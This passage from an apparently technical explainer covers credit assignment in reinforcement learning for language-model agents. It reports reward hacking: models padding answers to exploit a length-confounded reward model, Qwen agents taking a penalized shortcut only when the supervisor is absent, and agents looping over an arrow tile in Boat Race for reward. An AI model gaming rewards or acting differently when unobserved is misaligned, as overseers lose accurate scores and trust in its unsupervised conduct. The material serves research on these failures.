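All these methods assume the mark is correct, which is reasonable when a program can compare the answer with a known solution. For many tasks nobody can write such a program, so developers train a *reward model* to predict which answers people will prefer.

A reward model can learn a confounded relation. Suppose that well-informed writers in its training data tend to write longer answers. People approve of 80% of the long answers and 40% of the short ones, but only because of what the writers know. If the reward model can't detect what the writers know and relies on length instead, it predicts approval rates of 0.8 for long answers and 0.4 for short ones, which is accurate for that data. A language model can then raise its reward from 0.4 to 0.8 by padding its short answers, although padding wouldn't change what people think of them. Style can mislead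 the reward model in the same way, for example if experts use more headings.

When padding raises an answer's score, better credit assignment makes the problem worse because it credits the padding for the increase. The remedies are the same as for any confounder. A developer can compare long and short answers of equal quality, or have people rate the same answer with and without padding.

Training can also favour length even when the mark is correct. HCAPO's formula averages over the steps within each attempt before it averages across attempts, so a failed attempt with ten times as many steps gets a tenth of the penalty on each step. TEMPO and Self-Credit average over all tokens in the group, which removes this advantage for long failures.

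Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested whether finer credit helps when the reward is wrong. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds of Leike and colleagues to text and used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In some of these worlds the agent receives an observed reward, while a hidden score measures what the designer wanted.

In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut carries a penalty only while a supervisor is present, though the designer always wants the agent to avoid it. The largest model reached an observed reward of about 40 but a hidden score of 25. In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps and receives rewards for crossing arrow tiles. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow, which earned an observed reward of about 22 but a hidden score near zero.

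Çağatan and Zhao then replaced GRPO with GiGPO in Absent Supervisor, and the agents still converged on the shortcut. They attribute this to exploration, since the agents never discovered the safe path. But even an agent that found the safe path would have no reason, under the observed reward, to keep to it when the supervisor is away. Better exploration may not help in Boat Race either. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model that completed laps without any training on the task, earned an observed reward of 24, hardly more than the 22 for stepping back and forth. In both environments the reward itself needs correcting, and dividing it differently among the steps would not do that.

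### Approaches the model stops sampling

Island Navigation, the gridworld where the agent must stay out of the water, is a clearer case of missing evidence because its observed reward matches what the designer wants. The agent loses a point for each step, and reaching the goal safely gives a total of about 45. The smaller models learned to walk into the water, which ends the episode early and so loses fewer points than wandering around. GRPO favoured this behaviour because the groups contained no better episodes. GiGPO made no difference here either, since there were no successful steps for it to credit.

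GRPO can produce something close to persistent avoidance. Advantages within a group sum to zero, so if all eight attempts begin with the same choice, the update has no net effect on that choice's probability, apart from the effects of clipping and attempt length. The untried alternative keeps its low probability, much as room A keeps its estimate of −5. An approach that the model takes 1% of the time appears in only about 8% of groups of eight, and even then it can become more likely only if it does better than the rest of its group.

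Penalties could push a useful approach into this position. Suppose a good search leads to success a quarter of the time and three attempts in a group use it. All three will fail 42% of the time. If they do and another attempt in the group succeeds, GRPO makes the search less likely, and Self-Credit's rule for repeated failures can add to the penalty. But Self-Credit did much worse without that rule, so in practice the extra penalties removed more bad searches than good ones. Yin and colleagues reduce the penalty later in training to leave more room for exploration.

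The gridworld experiments provide mixed evidence. In Distributional Shift, where a route past lava changes between training and testing, GRPO raised strongly negative scores to good ones at every model size. One 14-billion-parameter run also escaped the trap in Island Navigation and reached nearly the maximum score, but this did not hold across runs. Attempts to encourage exploration did little. A prompt to consider unexplored areas only delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor, and a longer record of past moves didn't prevent it. Varying individual tokens rarely produces a sustained change of plan. A small bonus for random token choices had no effect on the failures, and one ten times as large made the output incoherent.

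Loss of variety can be harmless. Under HCAPO, the average WebShop attempt shortened to about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 under GRPO, as the agent dropped actions that seemed unnecessary in hindsight. Tan and colleagues did not test whether the agent would resume a dropped action if a later change to the shop made it useful. Such a test would check directly for persistent avoidance, like Prasad's removal of a penalty after training.

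Developers can do the equivalent of forced visits with a language model by starting some attempts from an opening written by a person or a stronger model and letting the learner finish. Tran and colleagues describe a method, Tree-OPO, that takes such openings from a teacher's search. In Island Navigation, the developer could start some attempts one step from the goal, so that each group contains a success to compare with the drownings.
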